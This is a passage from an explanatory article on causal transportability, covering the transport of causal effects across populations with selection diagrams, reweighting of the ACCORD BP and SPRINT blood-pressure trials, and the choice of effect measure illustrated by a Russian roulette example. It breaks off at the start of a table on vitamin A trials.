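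Each component contributes one factor to the formula, which is the probability of the component's variables when an experimenter sets all the others. The target effect is the product of these factors, summed over every variable except the treatment and the outcome. In the reminder example, pill-taking and recovery are separate components, and their factors simplify to P*(z | do(x)) and P*(y | do(z)).

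The algorithm then searches for data to estimate each factor, starting with the target's ordinary records. If hidden causes make those unusable, it searches for an experiment, in the target or in a source, that removes the confounding. A source qualifies only if its S variables cannot affect the factor. If an experiment solves only part of the problem, the algorithm repeats the whole procedure on the smaller diagram that remains. One of Bareinboim's examples has six variables and ends with four factors, two estimated from the target's records and one from each of two sources.

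When several places can supply the same factor, the algorithm returns a weighted average of their estimates. Researchers can give more weight to the more precise estimates, as in a meta-analysis, but they average only quantities that are the same in all those places. For instance, if a third site had the target's phone network, they could pool its pill-taking rates with A's, whatever strain of the infection the third site had.

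### Completeness and impossibility

If some factor has no usable source, the algorithm fails and returns the part of the diagram responsible. Bareinboim proves that the algorithm is sound, meaning that every formula it returns is correct, and complete, meaning that it fails only when no correct formula exists. After a failure, researchers need different data or stronger assumptions, because a better statistical method can't help. He also proves that the do-calculus is complete for these problems, so its three rules are enough to derive any formula that exists.

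The impossibility proofs again use pairs of models that fit all the available data but give different answers for the target. The reminder example provides such a pair if researchers can't rule out a hidden cause of both pill-taking and recovery.

- **No hidden cause.** The figures in the table apply to every patient alike, and the effect in the target is 20 points.
- **A hidden cause.** Half the patients in each place have memory problems and a more advanced illness. In the target and in A, these patients take their pills only if reminded, while 60% of the others take them either way. In the target and in B, the pills do nothing for patients with memory problems, who have a 20% chance of recovery regardless. The others always recover if they take the pills and have a 20% chance if they don't.

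In the model with a hidden cause, 80% of patients in A take the pills when they get reminders and 30% when they don't, as in the table. If memory doesn't affect who takes the pills in B or who recovers from the resistant strain in A, all the other figures for the two sites match the table too. But in the target, the reminders change the behaviour of only the patients the pills can't help, so the reminders have no effect on recovery.

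Neither larger trials in A and B nor new experiments that randomised the pills themselves would show which model is right, because both models predict the same results for all of them. One site can show how many patients respond to reminders and another how many benefit from the pills, but neither shows whether they are the same patients. This is why the algorithm keeps variables with a hidden common cause in one component.

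Ordinary records from the target would be enough to recover the effect if reminders had gone out there for reasons unrelated to patients' prospects. If a hidden cause also linked who gets reminders to who takes the pills, those records would not be enough. The diagram would then contain what Bareinboim calls a hedge, a group of variables tied together by hidden causes that includes the treatment, with a smaller group inside it that excludes it. The effect cannot be recovered if, in every setting, either an S variable points into the smaller group or no available experiment breaks up the larger one. Bareinboim proves that such structures, defined with some further conditions, are the only obstacles.

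The prediction becomes possible again if researchers can assume that the pills raise every patient's chance of recovery by the same 40 points. The effect is then 20 points, regardless of which patients respond to the reminders.

### When only some experiments are possible

Researchers often cannot randomise the variable they care about. Bareinboim gives the example of cholesterol and heart failure, where they can assign people to diets but not to cholesterol levels. Suppose diet affects the heart only through cholesterol, and nothing else confounds cholesterol and heart failure once diet is randomised. Then

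P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | x, do(z)),

where x is the cholesterol level and z the assigned diet. Researchers compare people who were assigned the same diet but have different cholesterol levels. The formula holds even if people in the source and the target ordinarily eat differently, because the experiment overrides their usual diets.

With several sources, it matters which experiment took place where. In another of Bareinboim's examples, diet affects cholesterol, cholesterol affects a biomarker, and the biomarker affects heart failure. One site can randomise the biomarker and the other can randomise diet. With w for the biomarker, the target effect is

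P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_w P_A(y | do(w)) P_B(w | x, do(z)).

If the two sites swap experiments, so that A randomises diet and B randomises the biomarker, no method can recover the effect. For another pair of diagrams, the effect is recoverable if one site randomises both variables, but not if each site randomises one of them. Researchers therefore can't tell whether they have enough experiments just by counting them.

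These results assume that every source recorded all the variables in the diagram. In practice, one study might have recorded only some of them, while another enrolled only patients already in hospital. *Causal Effect Identification from Multiple Incomplete Data Sources* (Karvanen, 2019) presents do-search, a program for such mixtures. It starts from whatever distributions the user has and applies the do-calculus and the ordinary rules of probability in every order it can, looking for a way to derive the target effect. It can handle problems for which no specialised algorithm existed, such as transport from a source whose sample was selected in a biased way.

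Do-search, however, offers a weaker guarantee. Every formula it finds is correct, but a failed search proves impossibility only for kinds of problem where the do-calculus is already known to be complete. According to *Do-search* (2020), a later description of the program, nobody had shown this for the general case of data from multiple sources. The search also slows down rapidly as the number of variables grows.

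### A known diagram and unlimited data

All these methods assume the diagram is correct. Suppose the health service mixed up the two sites, and the target actually had A's resistant strain and B's poor phone network. The effect would be 10% of 10 points, or 1 point. If the target resembled A in both respects, the effect would be 5 points, and if it resembled B in both, 4 points. The two trials are equally compatible with all four answers, so without data from the target, the health service could discover the mistake only after sending the reminders.

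Some recent work tries to do without the diagram. *CIDER-FM* (2026) describes a model trained on many simulated causal systems. Given data from several experiments on a new system, the model predicts the results of further interventions without being told which variables affect which. All the experiments must come from the same system, though, so the method combines experiments but doesn't handle differences between places.

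The theory also assumes that every probability is known exactly, as if each study had unlimited data. Suppose instead that each trial of the reminders had 400 participants, half of whom received them. The 95% margins of error on the two overall effects would be about 10 points either way, so neither the 5-point effect nor the 4-point effect would be distinguishable from zero. The combined prediction of 20 points would have a margin of only about 5.5 points, because both of the responses it uses are large, so it would be clearly above zero. That margin covers only sampling error, and would be just as narrow if the roles of the two sites had been swapped by mistake.

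*Estimation of causal dose-response functions under data fusion* (2025) addresses the statistical problem of estimating the effects of treatments given in continuous doses. Researchers must specify in advance which sources share the target's mix of people and which share its response to the treatment. The paper identifies conditions under which combining such sources is highly likely to reduce the estimate's error.

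### Settings described by different variables

The last major assumption is that all the settings share the same variables and arrows. Bareinboim and Pearl note that the arrows need not match exactly if researchers start from the target's diagram and add an S variable wherever the source differs from it. This does not solve the problem of studies that measured different variables, or the same variables in different detail.

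Schooltink and Zennaro (2026), in *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings*, approach this through causal abstraction, the study of when a coarse causal model faithfully summarises a detailed one. In their example, ecologists want a model of how predators and human hunting affect deer and squirrels. One existing model covers hunting, deer and squirrels. Another covers wolves, eagles, red deer, fallow deer and squirrels, but not hunting. The ecologists map both into the coarser model, adding red and fallow deer to get deer, and wolves and eagles to get predators. The mapping must preserve which shared variables influence which others, and which have common causes.

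Once the data are in the same terms, researchers can merge them. In a simulation with 2,000 observations from one model and 4,000 from the other, the merged data gave a better estimate of the joint distribution of deer and squirrels than either dataset alone. Its statistical distance from the true distribution was 0.22, compared with 0.34 and 0.77 for the separate datasets. Schooltink and Zennaro also estimate how predators and hunting vary together, which neither dataset recorded. That estimate relies on a method for filling in missing values, and researchers can't use the data to check whether those values are correct.

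This work makes datasets comparable but does not provide a transport formula. Several coarse models can be consistent with the same detailed models and still disagree about the variables they share. Schooltink and Zennaro conjecture that the answer is unique if at least one detailed model constrains each arrow, but do not prove it. The mapping also does not show whether deer in one forest respond to hunting as they do in another. Researchers would still have to mark any such difference with S variables.

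In *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026) apply abstraction directly to transport between a source and target with the same variables and arrows. They look for a single mathematical map that turns the source's results into the target's under every intervention, whereas Bareinboim and Pearl derive a separate formula for each effect. This requirement is stricter, and such a map may not exist even when every individual effect is transportable.

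When there is no exact map, their method finds an approximate one and puts an interval around each predicted effect. The researcher states how far the target's mechanisms may differ from the source's, and the interval is guaranteed to contain the true effect if the difference stays within that limit. This works even when no transport formula exists or nobody has collected data from the target. But so far the method requires linear models and a known diagram, and it assumes the model of the source has no error.

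Choosing the limit is difficult in practice. Felekis and colleagues tested the method on ecological data from Portland, predicting the effects of four interventions on canopy cover in one watershed. They first chose the limit that best reproduced the watershed's ordinary observations. This was 0.2, the smallest value they tried, but the actual shift was about 1.2. With that limit, the sharper of the two kinds of interval they computed missed the true effect for all four interventions. It contained all four once they raised the limit to 2, but they had no basis in the ordinary observations for choosing that value.

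## Blood-pressure trials applied to patients they left out

For many years doctors treating high blood pressure aimed for a systolic pressure (the higher number in a reading) below 140 mm Hg. Two large North American trials tested whether a target below 120 would prevent more heart attacks and strokes. The trial in people without diabetes found a clear benefit, but the one in people with diabetes did not.

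SPRINT randomised 9,361 people aged 50 and over who had a raised risk of cardiovascular disease but no diabetes. After a year, average systolic pressure was 121 in the intensive group and 136 in the standard group. The organisers stopped the trial early, after a median follow-up of 3.3 years. Each year, 1.65% of the intensive group had a heart attack, stroke, heart failure or another event in the main outcome, against 2.19% of the standard group. The hazard ratio was 0.75, meaning these events occurred at a 25% lower rate in the intensive group. Deaths from any cause were 27% lower (Grossman and Grossman, 2017, *Blood pressure control in type 2 diabetic patients*).

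ACCORD BP compared the same two targets in 4,733 people with type 2 diabetes and high cardiovascular risk. Average pressures after a year were 119 and 134, but the hazard ratio for the main outcome was only 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.73 to 1.06. Cushman, Evans and colleagues reported in *Effects of Intensive Blood-Pressure Control in Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* that strokes fell from 0.53% to 0.32% of patients a year. Serious adverse events due to the drugs rose from 1.3% to 3.3% of patients.

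The two results conflict less than they seem to. Dividing ACCORD BP's hazard ratio of 0.88 by SPRINT's 0.75 gives 1.17, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.91 to 1.51, so chance alone could account for the gap. SPRINT's main outcome also included heart failure, which intensive treatment reduced by 38%, while ACCORD BP's did not. Even so, by 2018 American heart specialists recommended a target below 130 for all adults with diabetes, while the American Diabetes Association kept a target below 140 for most of them.

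SPRINT excluded people with diabetes, and ACCORD BP enrolled only those at high risk, so neither trial represents American adults with diabetes as a whole. In *Generalizing Intensive Blood Pressure Treatment to Adults With Diabetes Mellitus*, Berkowitz, Sussman and colleagues (2018) tried to work out what ACCORD BP implied for that whole population.

### The conditions for using a trial elsewhere

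Statisticians who do this kind of work usually state their assumptions in potential outcomes and not in diagrams. Here Y(1) and Y(0) are a person's outcomes under intensive and standard treatment, X is the treatment the person receives, and Z is the list of measured characteristics. G is 1 for trial participants and 0 for members of the target population. (Many papers write S for this marker, but it is not the S of a selection diagram.) The conditions that Zou, Schwartz and colleagues (2026) list in *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* come down to these:

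- Consistency: a person who receives treatment x has the outcome Y(x), and x is the same treatment in the trial and in the target.
- Randomisation: Y(1), Y(0) ⊥ X | Z among trial participants, all of whom could have received either treatment.
- Exchangeability: Y(1), Y(0) ⊥ G | Z, so people with the same measured characteristics have the same distribution of potential outcomes in the trial and in the target.
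- Overlap: P(G = 1 | Z = z) > 0 for every z that occurs in the target.

Writing E* for a mean over the target, the target's average outcome under treatment x follows in three lines.

1. E*[Y(x)] = Σ_z E*[Y(x) | z] P*(z), which splits the target by its characteristics.
2. = Σ_z E[Y(x) | z] P*(z), by exchangeability. Overlap ensures that the trial has a value for every z.
3. = Σ_z E[Y | X = x, z] P*(z), by randomisation and consistency.

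This is the same formula used for age in the New York example, but it assumes exchangeability instead of S-admissibility. Degtiar and Rose point out that a weaker condition is enough for the average difference between treatments. Only the mean effect at each z has to be the same in both places. Z must therefore include the effect modifiers that differ between the two places, but it can leave out other causes of heart disease.

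Randomisation holds in ACCORD BP by design. Consistency is less certain, because the treatment was a blood-pressure target and each doctor chose the drugs to reach it. How blood pressure is measured also matters. Grossman and Grossman note that SPRINT used an automatic device that takes readings without a human, and that these readings are 7 to 10 mm Hg lower than a reasonably good office measurement of the same patient. A clinic that aimed for 120 mm Hg on its ordinary readings would therefore treat its patients more intensively than SPRINT did.

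Analysts can roughly check overlap by comparing the characteristics of the trial participants and the target patients. They can't check exchangeability without outcomes from the target population, but they can calculate how strong an unmeasured effect modifier would have to be to change the conclusion.

### Weighting the trial to match the target

Suppose a trial has 1,000 participants, 800 with high blood sugar and 200 with low. A survey of 1,000 people from the target population finds 400 with high blood sugar and 600 with low. In the high group, 12% have a cardiovascular event within five years with or without the treatment. In the low group, the treatment cuts that risk from 8% to 4%. The average effect in the trial is therefore a reduction of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 percentage points.

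To get the target's effect, an analyst puts both datasets together and works out, for each kind of person, the odds of being in the trial and not in the survey. Each participant's weight is the inverse of those odds:

w(z) = P(G = 0 | z) / P(G = 1 | z).

| Invented figures | High blood sugar | Low blood sugar |
|---|---|---|
| People in the trial | 800 | 200 |
| People in the survey | 400 | 600 |
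| Weight of each trial participant | 0.5 | 3 |
| Trial participants after weighting | 400 | 600 |
| Effect of treatment | 0 points | 4 points |

The weighted trial has the same mix of people as the survey, and its average effect is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 points, three times the original figure. The weights work because, by Bayes' rule, w(z) is proportional to P*(z)/P(z), the share of people with characteristics z in the target population divided by their share in the trial.

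Weighting makes the estimate less precise. The low group has 100 participants in each arm, so the whole benefit comes from 4 events under treatment and 8 in the other arm. Two more events under treatment would have halved the estimate to 1.2 points. A standard formula for the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², gives 500, so the weighted trial is about as informative as an unweighted one half its size. If the low group had only 20 participants, each would have a weight of 30, and if it had none, the weight could not be calculated.

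Real patients differ in too many characteristics to fit in a table like this, so analysts fit a regression model that uses all these characteristics at once to predict whether a person is in the trial or the survey, and take the odds from that model.

### ACCORD BP reweighted to the United States

Berkowitz and colleagues weighted 4,507 ACCORD BP participants to resemble a target group of 1,943 adults with diabetes, who represented about 26.7 million Americans. The target group came from NHANES, a national health survey with physical examinations and blood tests. They based the weights on about twenty characteristics, including age, race, education, insurance, smoking, past heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months. They capped the weights at the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, accepting some bias so that no patient would count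 too heavily.

Before weighting, the trial had 21.3 events per 1,000 patient-years under standard treatment and 19.0 under intensive treatment. After weighting, the rates were 20.2 and 14.4. The hazard ratio fell from 0.88 to 0.67 (95% interval 0.49 to 0.91). On these figures, treating 34 people intensively for five years would prevent one event, and treating 55 would cause one serious adverse event.

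The rate under standard treatment hardly changed, so the larger benefit comes from giving more weight to participants who had done well on intensive treatment, not from applying the trial to people at higher risk. Berkowitz and colleagues suggest that these participants had lower HbA1c and lower blood pressure. The original trial had also found larger benefits in patients with lower HbA1c and lower diastolic pressure, although neither difference was statistically significant. Weighting on demographic or clinical characteristics alone produced only part of the shift.

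The table shows how far the weights succeeded in making the trial resemble the country.

| Characteristic | ACCORD BP | After weighting | US adults with diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic pressure, mm Hg | 139 | 133 | 130 |
| HbA1c | 8.3% | 8.1% | 7.2% |
| Years with diabetes | 10.9 | 10.5 | 7.5 |
| Fasting glucose, mg/dl | 175 | 180 | 152 |
| Hispanic | 7% | 26% | 15% |
| Non-Hispanic white | 59% | 46% | 62% |

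Weighting closed about two thirds of the gap in blood pressure but only a quarter of the gap in HbA1c and a tenth of the gap in years with diabetes. It widened the glucose gap and overshot the share of Hispanic patients. These problems arose because the trial and survey populations overlap poorly. ACCORD required a history of HbA1c above 7.5%, which is higher than the national average. Its blood-pressure trial enrolled people aged 40 to 79, according to *Blood Pressure Variability and Outcomes Across Antihypertensive Regimens*, while the survey sample included people aged 20 and over.

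The confidence interval reflects the loss of precision but does not account for this problem. Judging by its width, the weighted analysis was about as precise as an unweighted trial of 1,700 people. Berkowitz and colleagues called the result hypothesis-generating until someone tested such predictions against later studies.

### Outcome models and doubly robust estimators

An analyst can also estimate the same quantity by using the trial data to fit a model that predicts a person's outcome under each treatment from their characteristics. The analyst then predicts both outcomes for everyone in the target survey and averages the difference. In the example with two blood-sugar groups, this gives 2.4 points, the same as weighting.

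Weighting and outcome modelling behave differently when overlap between the trial and the target population is poor. Suppose the benefit in a trial is zero at an HbA1c of 9% and 2 points at 8%. A straight-line model will predict 4 points at 7% and 6 points at 6%, whether or not the trial had any such patients. If it had few or none, weighting would become unstable or impossible, which would alert the analyst to the problem, whereas the model would still produce an estimate with no sign of trouble. Zou and colleagues make their extrapolation rule an explicit part of the model, as a straight line beyond the range of the trial, so that analysts can change the line and see how much the estimate changes.

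A doubly robust estimator combines the two approaches. It starts with the outcome model's predictions for the target and adds a correction, the weighted average of the model's errors in the trial. If m_x(Z) is the predicted outcome under treatment x, then

estimate of E*[Y(x)] = target average of m_x(Z) + weighted trial average of [Y − m_x(Z)] among those who received x.

An outcome model that wrongly ignores blood sugar predicts the trial's overall risks for everyone, 11.2% under standard treatment and 10.4% under intensive treatment, so it transports an effect of 0.8 points. Under standard treatment, the observed risk is 0.8 points above the prediction in the high group and 3.2 points below it in the low group. Weighted to the target's mix, these errors average 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 3.2 = −1.6 points, which lowers the prediction to 9.6%. The same correction under intensive treatment is −3.2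 points, which gives 7.2%. The difference is 2.4 points, which is the right answer. If the weights are wrong but the outcome model is right, the errors average zero within each group, so the wrong weights don't bias the estimate. The estimator therefore requires only one of the two models to be right, but it still requires exchangeability and overlap.

In *Transporting randomized trial results to estimate counterfactual survival functions in target populations*, Cao, Cho and Li (2024) tested such estimators on simulated trials. In one simulation, the true effect was a loss of 17.8 points in survival. A weighted estimate that used the wrong model of trial membership was off by about 10 points. Their preferred doubly robust estimator was off by less than 0.1 points when its outcome model was right, and by about 2 when all its models were wrong.

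They then applied it to ACCORD BP and the same NHANES sample and found almost none of the extra benefit that Berkowitz and colleagues had reported. After five years, intensive treatment kept 1.0 more people in every 100 free of an event in the trial and 0.7 more in the American population. Berkowitz and colleagues had reported one event prevented for every 34 people treated, or about 2.9 in 100.

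Berkowitz and colleagues also ran a doubly robust check, which favoured intensive treatment even more strongly than their weights did, so choosing the more robust method does not settle the disagreement. Cao and colleagues limited the influence of rare patients by a different rule, added interactions between characteristics, and allowed for the possibility that patients with certain characteristics were more likely to leave the study early. Their published results do not show which of these choices made the difference. Cao and colleagues' interval for the American population runs from 3.4 fewer people free of an event to 4.8 more, so it includes both answers. Few trial participants resembled the typical American with diabetes, so there may not be enough data to settle the question.

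### The BPROAD trial in China

Bi, Li and colleagues (2024) reported BPROAD, a much larger trial that randomised 12,821 people with type 2 diabetes at 145 sites across China to the same two targets. Over a median of 4.2 years, the main outcome occurred in 1.65 per 100 patients a year under intensive treatment and 2.09 under standard treatment (hazard ratio 0.79, 95% interval 0.69 to 0.90).

So intensive treatment can work in people with diabetes, as the reweighted analysis predicted. The size of the benefit is a much weaker guide to which analysis was more accurate. BPROAD's hazard ratio of 0.79 lies inside the confidence intervals of both the original ACCORD BP result (0.88) and the reweighted one (0.67), and is proportionally nearer the original. But BPROAD's 4.4 events prevented per 1,000 patient-years is nearer the reweighted 5.8 than the original 2.3.

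BPROAD also supports the simpler explanation that ACCORD BP was too small. Its designers expected 4% of the standard group to have an event each year, but only 2.09% did. For BPROAD, Bi and colleagues planned for 2% and enrolled nearly three times as many people. If this explanation is right, there was a real benefit in ACCORD BP's own patients, and finding it did not require reweighting them.

BPROAD was run in China, so it is only a partial test of a prediction about Americans. Its patients had a mean body-mass index of 26.7, against 32.8 in the American survey. They also had more strokes, with 1.50 per 100 patients a year in the standard group against 0.53 in ACCORD BP, even though the overall event rates were identical. A treatment that mainly prevented strokes would look better in China for that reason alone, but in BPROAD the hazard ratio for stroke was 0.79, the same as for the main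 outcome.

More importantly, BPROAD left out many of the same people as ACCORD BP. Its participants had a raised cardiovascular risk and averaged a systolic pressure of 140 and ten years with diabetes. The disputed part of the prediction concerns Americans with milder and more recent diabetes, and BPROAD provides little evidence about them. A better test of the method would reweight ACCORD BP to match BPROAD's patients and compare the prediction with BPROAD's results.

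### The simultaneous blood-sugar treatment

Reweighting on patients' characteristics can't correct for another feature of ACCORD BP, its blood-sugar treatment. *Effects of Intensive Systolic Blood Pressure Control on Kidney Outcomes* describes how the researchers also randomised every participant to one of two blood-sugar targets, an HbA1c below 6.0% or between 7.0% and 7.9%. About half the patients were therefore receiving unusually aggressive blood-sugar treatment during the blood-pressure comparison.

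This may have hidden the benefit. Bi and colleagues report that intensive blood-pressure treatment substantially reduced cardiovascular risk among patients with the ordinary blood-sugar target but did not reduce it among those with the strict one. The test for a difference between these groups gave P = 0.08. Grossman and Grossman describe a longer follow-up of 3,957 of the patients, with a median of 8.8 years, in which the difference became significant (P = 0.037). Among patients with the ordinary blood-sugar target, the hazard ratio was 0.79, the same as in BPROAD, where doctors also managed blood sugar in the ordinary way.

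In a selection diagram, S points to blood-sugar treatment, because the trial set it differently from everyday practice, and blood-sugar treatment modifies the effect. Since the researchers randomised and recorded it, they can simply transport the result from the half of the trial that had ordinary blood-sugar treatment. Berkowitz and colleagues included a term for blood-sugar treatment in their model, but this accounts only for its own effect on event rates. Their weighted hazard ratio still averages over both halves of the trial, as if half of American patients had a blood-sugar target below 6.0%.

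The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive. During the longer follow-up, doctors no longer aimed for the strict blood-pressure target, and the gap between the groups shrank from 14.5 to 4.2 mm Hg. The *Brazilian guidelines on prevention of cardiovascular disease in patients with diabetes* cite another analysis, which found significantly fewer major events among patients on both intensive treatments than among patients on neither. This rules out the simple idea that the two treatments cancel each other's benefits when combined, but it would fit either treatment helping and the other adding little more.

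### Comparing the patients the two trials share

Another way to reconcile SPRINT and ACCORD BP is to compare only similar patients. Berkowitz and colleagues cite a reanalysis by Buckley and colleagues, which included only the ACCORD BP participants who could have joined SPRINT if they had not had diabetes. This excluded, for instance, people under 50 and those with a previous stroke. Among the rest, intensive treatment did reduce a combined measure of cardiovascular events, as it had in SPRINT.

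Restricting the comparison like this avoids extreme weights and extrapolation, but it answers a narrower question. The trials still don't overlap on diabetes, since everyone in ACCORD BP had it and nobody in SPRINT did. The agreement between their results is a rough check on whether diabetes modifies the effect. If it did so strongly, the results should still have differed after the other differences between the trials were removed.

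There are medical reasons to think diabetes might change the effect of intensive blood-pressure treatment. In an editorial summarised in medwireNews' *Reweighting simulation may reconcile SPRINT, ACCORD BP findings* (2018), George Bakris and Tamar Polonsky argue that diabetes ages the blood vessels. Patients with advanced damage may then be more likely to suffer from poor blood flow when doctors lower their blood pressure intensively. On this view, the relevant effect modifier is the condition of a patient's small vessels, and a diabetes diagnosis is only a crude measure of it.

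A trial that includes patients with and without diabetes gives more direct evidence, because everyone follows the same protocol. Bi and colleagues describe one, ESPRIT, in which the hazard ratio was 0.88 overall and 0.91 (interval 0.77 to 1.08) among the 4,359 patients with diabetes. These results give no sign of a large difference in effect between the two groups, but they can't exclude a moderate one.

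### SPRINT applied to patients with kidney disease

SPRINT included about 2,650 people with chronic kidney disease, but they were not typical of the patients kidney doctors see. In *SPRINT Treatment Among Adults With Chronic Kidney Disease*, Kurella Tamura, Huang and colleagues (2025) transported the results to 85,938 patients of the Veterans Health Administration and 13,983 patients of Kaiser Permanente in Southern California. These patients were on average 76 and 77 years old, compared with 68 in SPRINT, and had more protein in their urine but less existing cardiovascular disease.

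The researchers fitted outcome models to SPRINT and used them to predict outcomes in the two health systems. Unlike Berkowitz and colleagues, they restricted the target population to people who met the trial's entry criteria. This protects overlap, but the estimates do not cover patients with kidney disease who would not have qualified.

They predicted that four years of intensive treatment would lower the risk of a major cardiovascular event by 5.1 percentage points among the veterans and 3.0 points among the Kaiser patients, and raise the risk of adverse events by 1.3 and 3.1 points respectively. They concluded that SPRINT's effects on cardiovascular events, deaths and adverse events carried over to both populations, but that its effects on cognition and the progression of kidney disease did not carry over to at least one of them.

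U.S. Medicine quotes the researchers as estimating that four cardiovascular events were prevented for every serious adverse event among the veterans, and one for each among the Kaiser patients. These ratios are very uncertain, because the 95% interval for cardiovascular events among the veterans runs from a reduction of 9.8 points to an increase of 3.2, and the intervals for the other three estimates also include zero.

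ConsultantLive's *Intensive Blood Pressure Targets Could Benefit Clinical CKD Populations, Study Finds* notes that the researchers had no independent way to validate the predictions. The Hospitalist adds that health records often omit characteristics such as a short life expectancy, which could change how much a patient gains from treatment. It also notes that SPRINT took place before doctors widely prescribed several newer drugs for kidney disease and diabetes, including SGLT2 inhibitors. If these drugs change the effect of intensive blood-pressure treatment, as strict blood-sugar treatment may have done in ACCORD BP, reweighting SPRINT's patients won't reveal it, because almost none of them were taking the drugs.

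## Russian roulette and the choice of effect measure

Reweighting the blood-pressure trials assumes that people with the same measured characteristics respond equally in both places. Whether two groups respond equally depends on how researchers measure the effect. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, give an example from older trials of blood-pressure drugs. Treatment cut the five-year risk of stroke from 1.5% to 0.9% in low-risk patients and from 20% to 12% in higher-risk ones. The effect measured as a ratio is a 40% reduction in both groups, but the difference in risk is 0.6 percentage points for low-risk patients and 8 for higher-risk ones.

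The epidemiologist Anders Huitfeldt uses Russian roulette to show how researchers might choose between effect measures. Cinelli and Pearl (2020), in *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms*, set the example in Los Angeles and Chicago. Each city runs a trial in which the treatment is one round of the game, played with a six-chamber revolver and one bullet. People also die of other causes during the trial, more of them in Chicago.

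| | Los Angeles | Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among non-players | 1% | 10% |
| Deaths among players | 17.5% | 25% |
| Risk difference | 16.5 points | 15 points |
| Risk ratio | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| Odds ratio | 21 | 3 |
| Survival ratio | 5/6 | 5/6 |

The risk difference is one risk of death minus the other, and the risk ratio is one risk divided by the other. The odds ratio is the same division applied to the odds, which are the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving. The survival ratio is one chance of surviving divided by the other: 82.5% divided by 99% in Los Angeles, and 75% divided by 90% in Chicago.

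Only the survival ratio carries over from Los Angeles to Chicago, because in both cities the gun kills one in six of the players who would otherwise have lived. If we applied the Los Angeles risk ratio to Chicago, we would predict that 175% of players die. Using the risk difference instead gives 26.5%, which is closer but still too high, because the gun can't kill people who would have died anyway.

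### Huitfeldt's criticism and the reply

Suppose nobody plays in New York, where 5% of people die over the same period. The survival ratio predicts that 20.8% would die if everyone played (1 − 0.95 × 5/6). A selection diagram containing only the game and death gives no prediction, because New Yorkers die at a different rate for reasons nobody has measured. S therefore points directly to death, and no S-admissible set exists.

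In *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects*, Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues (2016) object that this approach makes researchers account for too many variables. It carries over the outcomes under each treatment separately, so researchers have to account for every cause of the outcome that differs between the settings. To carry over an effect measure, they need to account only for the effect modifiers on that scale. For instance, the side effects of codeine may differ between Norway and Japan because variants of a gene involved in drug metabolism are more common in one country than in the other. If the risk ratio is the same for Norwegians and Japanese with the same variant, researchers can ignore the other causes of those symptoms. Huitfeldt criticised the diagram approach for "throwing the baby out with the bathwater". Pearl (2019) quotes the phrase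 in a blog post and disagrees.

Cinelli and Pearl reply that the diagram is right to forbid transport on the information it contains. It records that the game and other factors influence death, but not how they combine. The missing ingredient is a restriction on the form of the outcome's equation. Let H be 1 if other causes would kill the person, and B be 1 if the bullet is in line when they pull the trigger. Then

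Y = H or (X and B).

S now points to H, because health differs between the cities, but not to B, because the revolvers are the same. H and B share no cause. A person's outcome is Y(0) = H if they don't play and Y(1) = H or B if they do. So once we know whether a person would have died without playing, also knowing their city does not help us predict whether they would die playing.

1. P*(Y(1) = 1) = P*(Y(0) = 1) × P*(Y(1) = 1 | Y(0) = 1) + P*(Y(0) = 0) × P*(Y(1) = 1 | Y(0) = 0), which splits New Yorkers by whether they would have died anyway.
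2. = P*(Y(0) = 1) + P*(Y(0) = 0) × P*(Y(1) = 1 | Y(0) = 0), because the game never saves anyone.
3. = P*(Y(0) = 1) + P*(Y(0) = 0) × P(Y(1) = 1 | Y(0) = 0), because the last probability is the same in both cities.
4. = 5% + 95% × 1/6 = 20.8%.

The 1/6 comes from the Los Angeles trial, as (17.5% − 1%)/99%, and equals one minus the survival ratio.

The second step assumes monotonicity, meaning that the treatment never works in the opposite direction. Without this assumption, the Los Angeles trial alone puts New York's figure between 16.8% and 20.8%. Adding the Chicago trial gives two equations in two unknowns, the share of people the game kills and the share it saves. Solving them gives 1/6 and zero. The results of two trials can also be inconsistent with the model. If only 5% of Chicago's non-players had died, with 25% of players still dying, solving the equations would give −103% as the share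 of those saved by the game among people who would otherwise have died.

Huitfeldt is right that knowing how a treatment works can permit transport when unmeasured causes of the outcome differ, and that an ordinary selection diagram cannot represent this knowledge. But Cinelli and Pearl show that a causal model can include it, and that the same model can be used to identify when the survival ratio would give a wrong answer. For example, S would point to B if New York's revolvers had five chambers, and the third step would fail if some hidden factor affected both H and B. Neither side shows how to discover such an equation for a drug, whose workings researchers understand far less well than a revolver's, and Cinelli and Pearl explicitly set that question aside.

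### Treatments that cause harm and treatments that prevent it

In 1958 the biostatistician Mindel Sheps proposed using the survival ratio for treatments that raise a risk and the risk ratio for treatments that lower one. Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues explain the rule in *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (2021) using penicillin, which can cause a severe allergic reaction but prevents rheumatic fever after a throat infection.

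Suppose 1% of people have genes that make them react to penicillin. The drug then causes a reaction in 1% of those who would otherwise have had none, so the survival ratio is 0.99 whether the risk without penicillin is 0.1% or 10%. The risk ratio would be stable only if some people had a gene that protected them from every allergy as long as they avoided penicillin, which isn't realistic.

By contrast, the risk ratio is stable when a treatment prevents the outcome. If 80% of patients have a strain of bacteria that penicillin kills, the drug prevents 80% of the cases of rheumatic fever that would otherwise occur, so the risk ratio is 0.2 whatever the risk without treatment. Huitfeldt and colleagues note that the Cochrane Handbook, a guide to systematic reviews, also reports more consistent results for preventive treatments when researchers count the bad outcomes.

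Both arguments require monotonicity. They also require that susceptibility to the treatment be unrelated to a person's baseline risk, and equally common in the source and target among people with the same measured characteristics.

The choice of effect measure can change a medical decision. An Israeli study found that the Pfizer Covid-19 vaccine was associated with 3.2 times the usual risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. If a patient had an unusually high baseline risk of 1%, a doctor using this ratio would predict a risk of 3.2% after vaccination. A doctor using the survival ratio from the same study, 0.999973, would predict about 1.003%. This second prediction would be too low if whatever makes the patient prone to myocarditis also makes them more sensitive to the vaccine.

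Cinelli and Pearl tried the preventive version on three trials of vitamin A supplements for young children. The ratios and differences below are calculated from the death counts they report.

| Trial | Deaths without supplements | Deaths with supplements | Risk ratio | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
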